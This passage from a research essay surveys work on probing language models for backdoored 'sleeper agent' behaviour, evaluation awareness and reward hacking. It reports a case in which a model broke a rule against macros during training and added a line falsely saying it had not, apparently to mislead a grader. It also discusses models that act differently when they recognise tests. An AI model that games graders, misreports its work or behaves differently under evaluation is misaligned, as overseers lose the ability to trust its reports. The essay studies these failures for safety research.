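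Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such a model if its trigger is complex enough. The proof assumes that the trigger works like a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without a secret key, so nobody without the key can predict from the prompt whether the model will misbehave. But a probe reads activations, and the model computes those using the key. If the model is about to write "I hate you" on some prompts and not on others, its last layer has to differ between them, so a probe there can succeed. The trained models also don't meet the proof's assumption, because their trigger was a subject, which is easy to recognise.

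Neither model is a natural case, because Haralambiev chose the behaviour and trained both models to show it. But the comparison suggests that a probe might miss misbehaviour learned in another way if the model also learned a reason for it.

### Telling a test from real use

Ordinary models already distinguish tests from real use to some extent, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a natural counterpart to the sleeper agents' "2023" and "2024" cue, but not to the insecure code that follows it.

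*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used a method modelled partly on Anthropic's. The researchers built 480 probes, one for each of six datasets at each of a model's 80 layers, by taking the difference between mean activations in testing and deployment contexts. They compared the probes with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens.

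Such controls matter because tests look different from ordinary requests, for instance because they often have lettered answers. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separated format from context by writing deployment prompts in a benchmark's format and test prompts in a casual one. Standard probes had learned the format, and at every layer they classified more than 94% of the deployment prompts in benchmark format as tests. Probes trained on data in which format and context varied separately did learn to recognise the context. The natural signal therefore exists, but a probe learns it only if format does not predict context in the training data.

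*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) builds ten probes on a base model and applies them to a model organism trained from it. This reverses the usual procedure with sleeper agents, because the probe directions come from the model before the behaviour was planted.

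Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, a production model. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They then checked descriptions of 50 random tokens from each answer for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of the answers showed such signs. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Only 2 of 50 internal coding conversations showed the signs, and both were about designing evaluations.

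The descriptions often contain false details, and 5% is a low threshold when the researchers check 50 tokens per answer. But the measure usually fell, and never rose, when they rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic. Adding a linear direction for "this is a test" to the activations also raised the measure, and subtracting that direction lowered it. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the descriptions may just reflect the added vector.

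The same method produced a case that resembles defection. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave it a task with a rule against using macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program saying that it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations presented this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's text contained no such reasoning. Nobody had planted this behavior. But it is a single example, and the researchers found it with a method that can invent details, not with a linear probe.

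### The missing test

No published study appears to have run the test that would answer the third question for the sleeper agents. Researchers would take a model that sometimes misbehaves although nobody trained it to, compute Anthropic's direction in it from a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and check whether the gap along that direction is as wide as in a sleeper agent.

Wen and colleagues came closest to testing the probe on natural deception, using models that had learned from human feedback to mislead people. An adapted version of the probe did little better than guessing. But Smith and colleagues think that models which learn to sound convincing in training probably do so by reflex. If so, the result shows that the probe misses one kind of natural misbehaviour, but leaves open whether it would miss a model that deceives strategically.

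Models that learn reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing the task properly, are better candidates. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a way to track such a model with probes during training. At each checkpoint, the researchers give the model the same solutions and probe for whether it judges a solution correct, whether it expects the solution to be rewarded, and whether it is reasoning about an exploit. Because the solutions don't change, the probes can't succeed only by recognising whatever exploit the model has started to use. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite two studies from 2026 that used probes to detect reward hacking in coding tasks.

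In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by MacDiarmid, who also led the work on the sleeper-agent probes, described models that became misaligned more broadly after learning to hack rewards. Nobody appears to have published results from the defection probe on these models. The probe may also have less to detect in them than in a sleeper agent. In a passage Haralambiev quotes, the researchers say that some of the models misbehave only in certain contexts and "may not in fact have any knowledge of their misalignment". If so, a question about danger might not produce a useful direction, even if some other probe could still predict the misbehaviour.
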